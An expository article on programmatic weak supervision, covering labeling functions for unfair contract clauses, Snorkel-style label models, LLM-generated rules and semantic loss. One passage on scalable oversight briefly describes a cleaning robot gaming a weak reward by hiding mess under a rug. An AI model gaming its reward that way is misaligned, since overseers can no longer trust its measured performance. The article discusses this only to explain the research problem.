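# Using symbolic rules to supply training labels when expert labels are scarce

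## What a label is and how a rule can replace it

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a machine-learning system to do a well-defined task. Someone collects examples, a competent person gives each one the right answer, called a label, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its answers mostly match the labels. The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where each x is an example, such as a sentence or an X-ray image, and each y is its label. The aim is for the system to also answer correctly on examples that nobody has labeled.

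Unlabeled examples are usually easy to get, but labels are harder, and when only a doctor or a lawyer can supply them, there may be too few to start training. One remedy is to ask the expert for symbolic rules instead. These are explicit statements, written in code, logic or precise words, that a program can apply to millions of examples. Few experts can write down everything they know, so the rules won't cover every case, and much of the difficulty is in handling the cases they miss.

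### The price of an expert label

Contract review offers an unusually well-documented example of what labels cost. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes 510 commercial contracts in which law students, checked by experienced lawyers, marked 13,101 clauses of 41 types. The contracts were free because companies file them with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts them online, but labeling them was expensive. Each of the 9,283 pages was read at least four times, at five to ten minutes per reading, for a total of about 3,100 to 6,200 hours. At a lawyer's rate of $500 an hour, the team valued the work at over $2 million, or about $150 per labeled clause.

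The dollar figure is questionable, since law students do not bill $500 an hour. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for finding clauses to use in drafting contracts, used 12 unpaid attorneys and paid their student assistants $20 to $35 an hour. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal reasoning, drew on 39 legal experts and reports a labor cost of more than 100 yuan (about $14) per question. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate in October for attorneys to help train AI models. Hours are probably a better measure of scarcity than these prices. A PLawBench question took an average of three hours. For ACORD, two attorneys and a student scored every query-clause pair, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled disagreements.

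Before labeling anything in CUAD, each student had 70 to 100 hours of training. The students all worked from more than 100 pages of written instructions on how to recognize each type of clause. These instructions were already rules, but only trained people could apply them, and they had to do so by hand.

An expert label is the answer that a competent person gives for one example, whether or not any model has seen that example. An expert judgement is such a person's verdict on something a model has produced. Some of the hours that AI developers now buy from experts go into grading what a model has written, which takes up the same people's time as labelling.

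### Unfair sentences in online contracts

Terms of service are the contracts people accept when they open an account with an online platform. Some of their clauses are unfair to consumers under European law, and a lawyer can mark these sentence by sentence. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) did this for 50 contracts and found a potentially unfair clause in 1,032 of their 12,011 sentences, or 8.6%. *Text to Trust* (2025) trained language models on sentences from this collection, drawn from the 9,414 left after removing fragments of under five words. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) doubled the number of contracts to 100. Four legal experts did that work over eighteen months.

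A concept is an intermediate fact about an example, from which rules derive the example's label. Two concepts are enough here. Concept A is that the company may end the service at will, and concept B is that it may change the terms on its own. Academia.edu's terms contain a plain case of A, reserving the right to terminate the service and the agreement "at any time and without prior notice". Twitter's contain a plain case of B: "We may revise these Terms from time to time." Both concepts follow categories that lawyers already use. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for language models, defines unilateral termination as the provider's power to end or suspend the service at its discretion, and unilateral change as the provider's power to modify the terms or the service.

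The experts graded clauses as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair, and the learning task counts the last two grades as unfair. They graded clauses allowing termination at will as clearly unfair, but those allowing unilateral change as at most potentially unfair, because the European Court of Justice had not yet ruled on one.

The grades rest on a general legal test in EUR-Lex's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993). A term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between them to the consumer's detriment. A keyword search cannot detect a significant imbalance, and sometimes a lawyer cannot either from the sentence alone. Lippi and colleagues give the example of a right to terminate that both sides hold, which might be fair in general but unfair where the consumer would lose purchased apps or an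 email address. In Dropbox's terms, the experts marked a paragraph that sends disputes to courts in San Francisco as clearly unfair, and they marked the next paragraph, which exempts anyone whose country guarantees consumers a local court, as clearly fair.

### What an expert can write instead of labels

The most direct substitute for a label is a rule that takes one example and returns a label for it. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh et al., 2022) defines such a rule as a function λ from the set of examples X to Y ∪ {−1}, where Y is the set of labels and −1 means that the rule abstains. When the rule is written as a small program, it is called a labeling function. For contracts, an expert might write a rule that labels a sentence unfair if it contains both "terminate" and "sole discretion", and abstains otherwise.

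The rule is crude, but it is a reasonable guess. Lippi and colleagues found that "any time", "sole discretion" and "terminate your" were among the word pairs that most helped one of their trained classifiers separate unfair from fair sentences. The rule labels the Academia.edu sentence unfair, as the experts did. It also agrees with the experts on a DeviantArt sentence, quoted by Ruggeri and colleagues, about closing accounts that the company in its sole discretion considers inactive. But that sentence permits termination for inactivity, not termination at will, so the rule would be wrong here as a detector of concept A, even though its "unfair" label is correct.

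A constraint works on answers and never looks at the text. Suppose a model has to give three yes-or-no answers about a sentence: whether A holds, whether B holds, and whether the sentence is unfair. The lawyer may have no idea how to put the recognition of A into code, and still be sure that a sentence with A or B in it is not fair:

(A ∨ B) → unfair

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The constraint forbids the three combinations in which A, B or both hold and the sentence counts as fair. It allows the other five but provides no information about which of them is correct for a particular sentence. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint by answering "not A, not B, fair" for every sentence in the collection.

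The most ambitious option is to write down the knowledge itself, as facts and general rules, and let a program deduce the label. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, use university admission as their example. An applicant needs a recognized bachelor's degree and an English certificate at level C1. From an applicant's record, the rules derive "admitted" or "not admitted" along with every missing requirement, and the chain of deductions is a proof of the label. The same rules can label any number of invented applicants. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only as good as the rules. The evidence so far is also thin, since they had prepared 144 such cases but report only one demonstration run and no measurements.

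The same piece of expertise can often take any of these forms. Ruggeri and colleagues listed in plain English the reasons a clause of each type can be unfair, including 28 for termination clauses and 7 for change clauses. One of the 28 is that the clause mentions termination without stating the grounds for it. A programmer could turn that reason into a text search, and a logician could turn it into a premise. Ruggeri and colleagues instead gave the reasons to a neural network as reference material, and the network matched or beat conventional classifiers on all five types of clause they studied.

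### Coverage, accuracy and gaps

Coverage is the share of examples on which a rule, or a set of rules, does not abstain. Accuracy is the share of the resulting labels that are correct. Neither number is very useful without both the other and the frequency of each label. For example, the rule "every sentence is fair" covers all of the 12,011 sentences with 91.4% accuracy but never finds an unfair clause.

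A more useful example is a program that recognizes every termination and change clause, labels it unfair, and abstains on everything else. Lippi and colleagues counted 236 termination clauses and 188 change clauses. At one sentence per clause, the program covers at most 424 of 12,011 sentences, or 3.5%. Its accuracy on those sentences is perfect, but it labels no more than 41% of the unfair sentences. The rest belong to six other types, such as forced arbitration, removal of a user's content and limits on the company's liability, the largest type with 296 clauses. Concept A alone covers even fewer unfair sentences, because the 236 termination clauses include some that list specific grounds for termination. Adding a rule that labels everything else fair raises coverage to 100%. Accuracy over the whole collection is still as high as 94.9%, but at least 608 unfair sentences that previously had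 no label now have a wrong one.

A rule set is partial if it leaves some cases unlabeled or leaves more than one answer possible. When the only answers are fair and unfair, these are equivalent, because leaving both open does not help label the case. With more answers to choose from, a rule can eliminate some without settling on one. The task in *LegalBench* is to decide which of eight types a clause belongs to, if any, and a rule might narrow a sentence containing "sole discretion" to termination, change or content removal. Zhang and colleagues describe a method built to accept such rules, which return a subset of the possible classes.

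The directive comes with a partial rule set. Its Annex lists 17 kinds of suspect term, including ending an open-ended contract without reasonable notice unless there are serious grounds (item (g)) and changing the terms without a valid reason specified in the contract (item (j)). The list is "indicative and non-exhaustive", so a term missing from it may still be unfair, and a term on it only "may be regarded as unfair". In the text on EUR-Lex, item (j) also allows a company to reserve the right to change an open-ended contract, provided that it must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. The constraint (A ∨ B) → unfair is therefore a simplification, especially for B.

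A rule program can declare a set of records complete, so that a missing fact counts as false rather than unknown. In the admission example, one applicant has a bachelor's degree and no language record. The rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use normally treats a missing fact as unknown, which would leave this applicant undecided. Their program declares the language records complete, so the applicant gets the label "not admitted". If the university had mislaid the applicant's certificate, this label would be wrong even though the deduction was valid.

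### The link with scalable oversight

Training on labels made by rules is called programmatic weak supervision. Many writers use "weak supervision" more loosely to mean semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. In alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, the term often means using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

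The comparison between rules and human oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists rule-made labels among the possible answers to a problem it calls scalable oversight. The problem is how to make efficient use of a "limited oversight budget". The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want an office that would still please the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has time to inspect every training example that closely, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under the rug.

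One proposal on the list is to train the robot with only a few careful evaluations. The robot learns by trial and error but sees its reward, the score for how well it did, in only a small share of episodes. Amodei and colleagues suggest an experiment in which that share is 10%. From those episodes, the robot must learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and under what conditions. In a more efficient version, it chooses which episodes to request a score for.

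Another proposal is distant supervision, in which people supply noisy hints about many decisions at once instead of evaluating single decisions. A hint can be a statistic that should hold on average, or a rule that generates a large number of weak labels. Amodei and colleagues considered the two proposals complementary but tested neither, so their paper is evidence that both address the same problem, but it doesn't show which works better.

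They also saw an obstacle for the rules, because the usual methods assume that examples are independent of one another and come from one unchanging source. Sentences from a set of contracts fit that assumption fairly well, since labeling one sentence does not change the next. But a robot's next situation depends on what it has just done, and the situations it meets change as training changes its behavior. Rules that covered nearly every situation in the first week of training may abstain on most of those in the third.

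## Combining rules that vote

One rule covers few examples, so an expert usually writes several, and eventually two of them disagree. Suppose a lawyer already has the rule about "terminate" and "sole discretion" and adds another that labels a sentence fair if it contains "notice", because reputable companies give notice. On the Academia.edu sentence, which reserves a right to terminate "without prior notice", the old rule votes unfair and the new one votes fair. Settling thousands of such conflicts automatically requires knowing how accurate each rule is. The lawyer could measure this by comparing the rules with expert labels, but the rules were meant to avoid the need for those labels.

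Ratner, De Sa and colleagues showed in *Data Programming* (2016) that, under certain conditions, the rules' votes alone are enough to estimate each rule's accuracy. They released their software as Snorkel, and most later work either builds on it or offers an alternative to it.

### From votes to a trained model

The expert writes the rules, called labeling functions, and a program runs each one on every unlabeled example. This produces a table with a row for each example and a column for each rule. Each entry is the rule's label for that example, +1 or −1, or 0 if the rule abstains.

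The next step is to fit a label model, a statistical account of how such a table could have arisen. In the simplest version, each example has a hidden true label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Rule i votes with probability βᵢ (its coverage), and when it votes it is right with probability αᵢ (its accuracy). Given the true label, the rules vote independently of one another. The probability of a row of votes Λ together with a label Y is then

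P(Λ, Y) = ½ × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_m

where qᵢ is βᵢαᵢ if rule i votes correctly, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes wrongly, and 1 − βᵢ if it abstains. Nobody knows Y, so the fitting procedure adds the probabilities for Y = +1 and Y = −1 and searches for the accuracies and coverages that make the observed table most probable. With those in hand, Bayes' rule turns each row of votes into a probability p that the true label is +1.

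Last comes the end model, the classifier that someone will actually use. It trains on the examples themselves, and every example counts under both labels in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives an example a score s, with positive scores meaning +1, the loss on that example is

p × log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + e^s)

An example with p = 0.99 pushes the model strongly towards +1, while one with p = 0.5 only pushes the model's score towards zero.

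Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on relation extraction, where a system decides whether a sentence asserts a given relation, such as a mutation causing a trait. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the system flags). Across three collections of text and two kinds of end model, data programming scored 0.5 to 4.9 points higher than a baseline that ran the same rules in a fixed order and used the first vote. In a separate trial, a handful of bioinformatics researchers with no labeled training set spent under eight hours writing rules for tagging disease names and came within 10 points of a supervised system.

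### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The accuracy of rules can be worked out from their votes alone, and with three rules the arithmetic is short. In this example, the rules have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, they always vote, the classes are balanced, and the rules' errors are independent. The product of a rule's vote and the true label is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is the rule's accuracy minus its error rate, or its edge, which is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three rules.

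Nobody can observe these edges without labels. What anyone can observe is the product of two rules' votes, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Because Y × Y is always 1, the true label drops out, and independence makes the average product equal to the product of the two edges:

- rules 1 and 2: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- rules 1 and 3: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- rules 2 and 3: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

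That leaves three known numbers and three unknown edges. The edge of rule 1 is √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = √0.36 = 0.6, so its accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two rules. FlyingSquid, a label model from 2020, uses a similar "triplet method", and Zhang and colleagues note that it therefore needs no iterative fitting.

Suppose the three rules vote +, +, −. If the true label is +1, the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224. If it is −1, the probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036. The positive class therefore has probability 0.224/0.260, or about 0.86.

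This method depends on two assumptions. The rules have to be right more than half the time, and someone has to vouch for that, because rules with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree with each other as often as rules with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The classes also have to be balanced, or the label model has to be given their actual proportions. Only 8.6% of the contract sentences were unfair. If three rules had accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on both classes, and the first two voted "unfair" on one of those sentences while the third voted "fair", the probability of "unfair" would be 0.37, but a label model that assumed balance would calculate 0.86.

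### What the theorem guarantees

Ratner and colleagues proved that the error of this procedure falls with the amount of unlabeled data at the same rate as the error of ordinary supervised learning falls with labeled data. In the simplified statement, there are m ≥ 2,000 rules (the full version allows any number), each with a coverage between 0.3 and 0.5 and an accuracy between 0.8 and 0.9. The number of unlabeled examples has to be at least

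(356/ε²) × log(m/3ε)

The estimated accuracies then have an expected squared error of at most ε² per rule on average, and so do the estimated coverages. The end model's expected loss exceeds that of the best linear model by at most χ + ε/(27ρ), where ρ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and χ is the error from the training algorithm itself.

Halving the error ε takes roughly four times as much data. For 2,000 rules, the formula gives about 313,000 unlabeled examples at ε = 0.1 and 1.35 million at ε = 0.05. These numbers are not a practical guide, because an error of 0.1 is as wide as the whole range the theorem assumes for the accuracies. The rate is more useful, since it shows that an expert can write a fixed set of rules and then improve the result by collecting more text.

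The theorem's conditions are strict, though. The label model must be true, which includes the rules being independent given the label. An example's features must also carry no information about its label beyond what the votes provide. Taken literally, this means that no classifier could do better than guess on examples where every rule abstains. There would be practically no such examples with 2,000 independent rules, each voting on at least 30% of examples, but real rule sets are much smaller. Ratner and colleagues' sets had between 7 and 146 rules, and the set of 7 covered 7.7% of the candidates, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the other 92.3%.

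### Rules that copy each other

Now suppose rule 3 is a copy of rule 2, with accuracy 0.7. This happens easily, such as when one rule searches for "sole discretion" and another for "discretion". The average products become 0.24 for rules 1 and 2, 0.24 for rules 1 and 3, and 1 for the copies. The estimated edge of rule 1 is then √(0.24 × 0.24 / 1) = 0.24, which gives an accuracy of 0.62. The estimated edge of each copy is √(0.24 × 1 / 0.24) = 1, which gives an accuracy of 1.0.

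So the method rates rule 1, the best rule, as the worst and treats the copies as always correct. Rule 1 disagrees with the copies on 38% of examples and is right on 63% of those, but the label model gives its answer a probability of zero. The merged labels are 70% accurate, while rule 1's own labels are 80% accurate. More unlabeled data does not help, because the averages are already exact.

One remedy is to include the dependence in the label model. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two rules are similar, that one corrects or reinforces another, or that two never vote on the same example. Each declaration adds a term to the model, and the fitting procedure estimates its strength. A second theorem gives the same rate for these richer models if, among other conditions, the votes usually leave little doubt about the label. On the disease-tagging task, declaring dependencies raised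 F1 by 2.3 points. Because people find dependencies hard to specify, later methods try to detect them automatically. Zhang and colleagues describe some that search the votes for statistical signs of dependence and one that analyzes the rules' source code.

Knowing that one rule is a copy still doesn't let the lawyer determine the rules' accuracies. Two distinct rules remain, and there is only one observed number, 0.24, from which to work out their two unknown edges. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 fit that number, and so do 0.75 and 0.74. The lawyer needs either another independent rule or a few labels.

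With 100 labeled examples, the estimated accuracy of rule 2 would be 0.70, give or take 0.05, which is enough to show that the rule isn't perfect. In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) use such estimates in a method that makes no assumption about how the rules depend on one another. They estimate each rule's error rate from 100 labeled examples, with a margin, and then consider every assignment of label probabilities that is compatible with the observed votes and, within the margins, with those error rates. For any group of examples, the smallest and largest share of a label across these assignments form an interval. If there is a 95% probability that all the margins hold, there is at least a 95% probability that all the intervals hold at once.

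If a label model gives each sentence in a group a probability above 0.9 of being unfair, but the interval for that group runs from 0.5 to 0.7, the lawyer knows not to use 0.9 as the threshold for accepting a label. Álvarez and colleagues also derive predictions that minimize the worst-case loss over the compatible assignments. These predictions had or tied for the lowest error rate on seven of eight datasets, although only one of the six competing methods also used the 100 labels. Because the method does without assumptions, its intervals are wide for small groups and for small sets of rules.

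### Abstention

In the simple label model, a rule is as likely to abstain on a positive example as on a negative one, so an abstention carries no information about the class. If rule 1 votes + and the other two abstain, the probability of the positive class is 0.8.

Many real rules can vote for only one label. The rule about "terminate" and "sole discretion", for example, can vote unfair but never fair. If it fired on 40% of unfair sentences and 1% of fair ones, its failure to fire would be mild evidence of fairness, multiplying the odds of "unfair" by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. The simple formula cannot represent such a rule because, under it, every rule votes both ways equally often on balanced data. Ratner and colleagues' more general model can represent it by using extra terms for each rule.

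Letting rules abstain is useful even when it seems unnecessary. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, generated large sets of rules for three datasets, with and without permission to abstain. At least one rule voted on every example either way, but allowing abstention raised the end model's F1 from 0.782 to 0.870 on YouTube comments, from 0.796 to 0.827 on news articles and from 0.596 to 0.617 on financial comments, presumably because the votes it removed were little better than guesses.

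### Why majority vote is hard to beat

For the three independent rules from earlier, with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a plain majority vote is right 78.8% of the time. The best possible weighting always sides with rule 1, so it is right 80% of the time. The two methods differ only when rules 2 and 3 both oppose rule 1. This happens on 18% of examples, and rule 1 is right on 53% of those. So even when the accuracies are known perfectly and the rules are quite unequal in quality, the label model gains only 1.2 points over a majority vote.

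In practice, the label model also has to estimate the rules' accuracies. *Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2023) compared majority vote with a later version of Snorkel's label model on five text datasets, training the same kind of end model on each set of labels. The table gives the end model's accuracy in percent, first with all the unlabeled data and then with only 100 unlabeled examples.

| Dataset | Majority, all data | Snorkel, all data | Majority, 100 examples | Snorkel, 100 examples |
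|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| ChemProt (chemical relations) | 51.4 | 51.0 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 80.8 | 82.1 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 77.1 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| YouTube (spam comments) | 92.9 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 87.5 |

With all the data, Snorkel is ahead on three datasets and majority vote on two, always by less than 2 points. With 100 examples, majority vote is ahead on four of the five. This may be because an average over 100 products of votes has a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than the 0.08 to be estimated for rules 2 and 3 in the agreement calculation.

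Other comparisons had similar results. In Álvarez and colleagues' experiments, majority vote had an error rate no higher than Snorkel's on seven of eight datasets, but on the eighth, Basketball, its error rate was 25% and Snorkel's was 11%. Lam and colleagues found the two within about a point of each other on film reviews and on requests to a voice assistant, but on financial comments an end model trained on Snorkel's labels had an F1 of 0.602, against 0.561 with majority vote. FlyingSquid, which assumes independence, scored 0.490 on the voice-assistant data, against 0.618 for majority vote. It is probably sensible to start with majority vote and switch only if another method does better on a few labeled examples.

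The original results are a weaker counterexample than they look, because Ratner and colleagues compared data programming with a fixed ordering of the rules and did not report a majority vote. The rules also contradicted each other on at most 2% of candidates, which left few conflicts to resolve. Most of the improvement probably came from using probabilistic labels, which let the end model give less weight to examples that only a weak rule had labeled.

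### Cases that no rule covers

The end model must label every example, including those on which all the rules abstain. It can do so because its input is the text of the example, not the votes. Suppose the rule about "terminate" and "sole discretion" has labeled a few hundred sentences unfair. Many of them will also contain phrases such as "for any reason" or "without liability", so training gives those phrases some weight too. The model can then label a sentence like "We may close your account for any reason" unfair even though no rule fires on it. The training data must also include sentences labeled fair, so a rule set that only votes unfair is not enough.

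Lam and colleagues report that Snuba, an older system that generates rules from a small labeled set, covered only 18.5% of the headlines in a clickbait dataset, and its labels for those headlines had an F1 of 0.895. The end model trained on these labels scored 0.932 on the whole test set. However, clickbait is easy to detect. On film reviews, Snuba covered 60.5% of cases with an F1 of 0.708, and the end model scored 0.697.

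The training procedure doesn't check the end model's answers on cases the rules don't cover, and these may differ systematically from the covered ones. An end model can also relearn the rules. If "sole discretion" predicts the training label perfectly, a classifier can fit the labels using that phrase alone. Sam and Kolter deliberately encourage this. They skip the merged labels and penalize the end model for disagreeing with each rule and for giving too little weight to the words the rule looks for. With 100 unlabeled AG News examples, their method reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for Snorkel. Relying more on the rules is worthwhile when data are scarce and the rules look for the right words.

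### Rules from language models

Writing good rules takes time and some programming, but a language model can do much of this work. The model could also label every example directly, but that needs a request for each example, whereas a rule needs only one request to write and then costs almost nothing to run. *Refining Labeling Functions With Limited Labeled Data* (2025) reports that direct labeling with GPT-4o was accurate but prohibitively expensive.

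Lam and colleagues' system, EXPONA, gives GPT-4.1 a description of the task and the possible labels and asks for keyword rules. It adds two more groups of rules, which are small classifiers trained on the roughly 1.5% of examples that have expert labels. It then tests all the rules on those labeled examples and discards any whose accuracy is below 90% of the best in its group. The remaining rules covered an average of 98.9% of examples across eleven datasets.

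The classifiers are included because keyword rules miss many examples. One Yelp reviewer complained that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours. None of the rules from Alchemist, an earlier system in which a language model writes the rules, matched this review, including one that looked for phrases such as "rude staff" and "terrible". Adding more rules helps only up to a point. On the voice-assistant data, going from 5 to 40 rules per group raised coverage from 92% to nearly 100%, but label quality peaked at 20 rules and then declined.

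To measure how much EXPONA adds to the labeled examples it needs anyway, Lam and colleagues also trained a small network on those examples alone. EXPONA's end model scored 16 F1 points higher than this network on YouTube comments, where there were 18 labels, and 11 points higher on financial comments, where there were 87. On the other nine datasets the gain was under 5 points, and on one of them it was zero.

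A few labels can also help repair existing rules, whatever their source. *Refining Labeling Functions* presents RuleCleaner, a system that does this, and illustrates it with Amazon reviews. One rule labels a review positive if it contains "star" or "stars", which works for "five stars" but fails for "one star". RuleCleaner first uses an optimization solver to find the fewest vote changes that give each labeled review enough votes and enough correct ones. It then adds a condition to the rule to produce the new votes. The repaired rule votes negative if the review also contains "one".

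In the example, Snorkel mislabeled three of five reviews before the repair and none after it, but those same five reviews guided the repair. The new condition would wrongly apply to "one of the best, five stars". The same run added a condition to a different rule so that a review with "money" and "yes" counts as positive, which looks like a result of how one customer happened to phrase a review. Making few changes limits this kind of overfitting. The paper reports significantly better labels on eleven real datasets, but acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee an improvement on unlabeled data.

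*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users define rules by filling in a configuration instead of writing code, and a language model suggests new rules and revisions. The system selects the examples on which the rules disagree most or the current model is least confident, and the user corrects their labels by hand. In a user study, people using DALL labeled at least as accurately as with Snorkel or a manual labeling tool, in much less time. The study's automatic baseline was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it provides little evidence about how DALL compares with direct labeling by current models.

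### SALUS: rules that look for wrong answers

Rules can also vote on whether an existing label is right. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) applied this to BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether a system can translate questions into database queries. Each question comes with a reference query written by a person, and many of these queries are wrong. For example, one should return the accounts of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary, but it returns a single account when several qualify.

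SALUS has four language models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) write their own query for each question. Then 44 labeling functions vote on whether the reference query is correct, or abstain. Sixteen compare what the queries return, sixteen compare their structure or look for known mistakes, and eleven check the reference against the wording of the question, for example whether a "how many" question has a query that counts. The last one summarizes the other votes. Snorkel's label model combines the votes, and the 250 references it rates most likely correct and the 250 it rates most likely wrong become training data. SALUS uses this data to learn when to trust each language model's verdict, given features of the reference query such as the number of tables it joins.

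On 298 references that people had checked, 166 of them faulty, SALUS found the errors with an F1 of 0.919. The label model alone scored 0.8896, and a majority vote of the four language models scored 0.8895. On a random sample of 200, the three scores were 0.855, 0.803 and 0.784. Most of the gain over the majority vote came from the model trained on the merged labels. Part of the gain came from training on labels for the test references. Without those references in its training data, SALUS scored 0.896 and 0.822 on the two test sets, still ahead of both alternatives.

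The groups of rules were usefully diverse. The average correlation between votes was 0.57 within a group and 0.08 between groups. Removing either the rules about results or the rules about structure lowered F1 by about 4 points, because the other group compensated, while removing both lowered it by 27 points.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of the reference queries in BIRD's development set are wrong, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%, even after BIRD's maintainers revised the set in November 2025. For Spider, an older benchmark, the estimate is 27%. To correct for false alarms and missed errors, they needed 200 hand-checked references from each version they audited. SALUS did worst on questions where the database was inconsistent, finding four of seven errors. All four language models had queried the same faulty data, so their results had little reason to differ.

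## Turning a logical constraint into a training loss

A constraint such as (A ∨ B) → unfair, where A is termination at will and B is unilateral change of the terms, rules out some combinations of labels without specifying the correct one. A neural network can still learn from the constraint because it outputs probabilities, and training can lower the probability of the forbidden combinations.

### The probability of satisfying a rule

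Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned this idea into a formula. Each output of the network is the probability that one statement is true. Imagine drawing "true" or "false" for every statement independently, with those probabilities. The semantic loss is

L = −log(probability that the draw satisfies the constraint)

That probability is a sum with one term for each combination of true and false statements that the constraint allows. Each term is the product of pᵢ for every true statement and 1 − pᵢ for every false one.

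Suppose a network gives a sentence probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for unfair. A and B are both absent with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the constraint then allows the sentence to be either fair or unfair. At least one is present with probability 0.64, and the sentence must then be unfair. The constraint therefore holds with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.552, and the loss is −ln 0.552 ≈ 0.59.

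Training moves each output in the direction that raises the constraint's value from 0.552. A small increase in the probability of "unfair" raises it by 0.64 times as much, and a small decrease in the probability of A raises it by 0.63 times as much. Training therefore favors the two corrections almost equally, and the rule doesn't indicate which one is right. If a lawyer has labeled the sentence as a case of A, the probability of A is 1 and the constraint holds only if the sentence is unfair, so training on the constraint changes only the verdict.

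An ordinary label is a constraint with exactly one solution. If an example belongs to the first of three classes, the constraint is "class 1, not class 2, not class 3", so the sum has a single term. The loss is −log p₁ − log(1 − p₂) − log(1 − p₃), the standard cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no outputs. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that the usual training of language models is also a special case, in which the constraint lists the observed words.

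Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. For example, it must match cross-entropy on labels, and making a constraint stricter must never lower the loss. Two ways of writing the same rule therefore always give the same loss.

### Exactly one class

The most common constraint in classification is that each example belongs to exactly one class. For three classes with outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the calculation is

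- only class 1: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only class 2: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only class 3: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582, which gives a loss of 0.54. Outputs of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have a loss of only 0.04, but so do (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The constraint favors confidence in any single class, so the model needs some labeled examples to learn which class is which. After that, the loss on unlabeled examples mostly increases whichever output is already highest.

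Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added the semantic loss on unlabeled images to the usual loss on a few labeled ones. They compared this with self-training, which uses the network's own predictions as labels when it is more than 95% confident, and with an entropy penalty, which discourages spread-out predictions but uses no logic. Ladder networks were the leading method at the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

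| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.5 | 94.3 |
| Self-training | 72.6 | 87.4 |
| Entropy penalty | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| Semantic loss | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Ladder network | 98.9 | 99.2 |

With 100 labels, semantic loss added 20 points to the plain network's accuracy, but the entropy penalty added 18, so most of the gain came from pushing the network toward confident predictions rather than from the logical constraint. With every label available, semantic loss made no difference. The experiment also used 10,000 other labeled images for validation, which someone with only 100 labels wouldn't have.

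These results are now mainly of historical interest. On photographs of clothing, accuracy with 100 labels was 86.7% with semantic loss and 69.5% without it. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, the gain with 4,000 labels was under 5 points in a single run. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that another method had already beaten theirs by 5 points on that set.

The loss favours decisive outputs partly because it assumes independent draws. With two classes, draws from outputs of (0.5, 0.5) satisfy the constraint only half the time, so a network that is rightly unsure has a loss of 0.69. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proved that such losses bias networks with independent outputs towards overconfidence and leave them unable to represent several valid options at once. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic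 AI* (2025) replies that the assumption helped learning in its experiments, and that the critique used a non-standard version of the loss that omits negative examples. But the penalty on (0.5, 0.5) follows from the 2018 formula, so the trained network's outputs are probably a poor guide to how uncertain it should be, even if the assumption helps it learn.

### Rules that link several answers

Constraints are more informative when the answer has many parts. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid with some connections removed, by predicting whether the path used each connection. All the training examples were labeled, yet without the constraint the network produced a valid path in only 7% of cases and the correct one in 5.6%. Adding the constraint that the answer must be a path between the two given points raised these figures to 70% and 28.5%, though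 most of the valid paths were still wrong. Accuracy on single connections fell slightly, from 86% to 83%.

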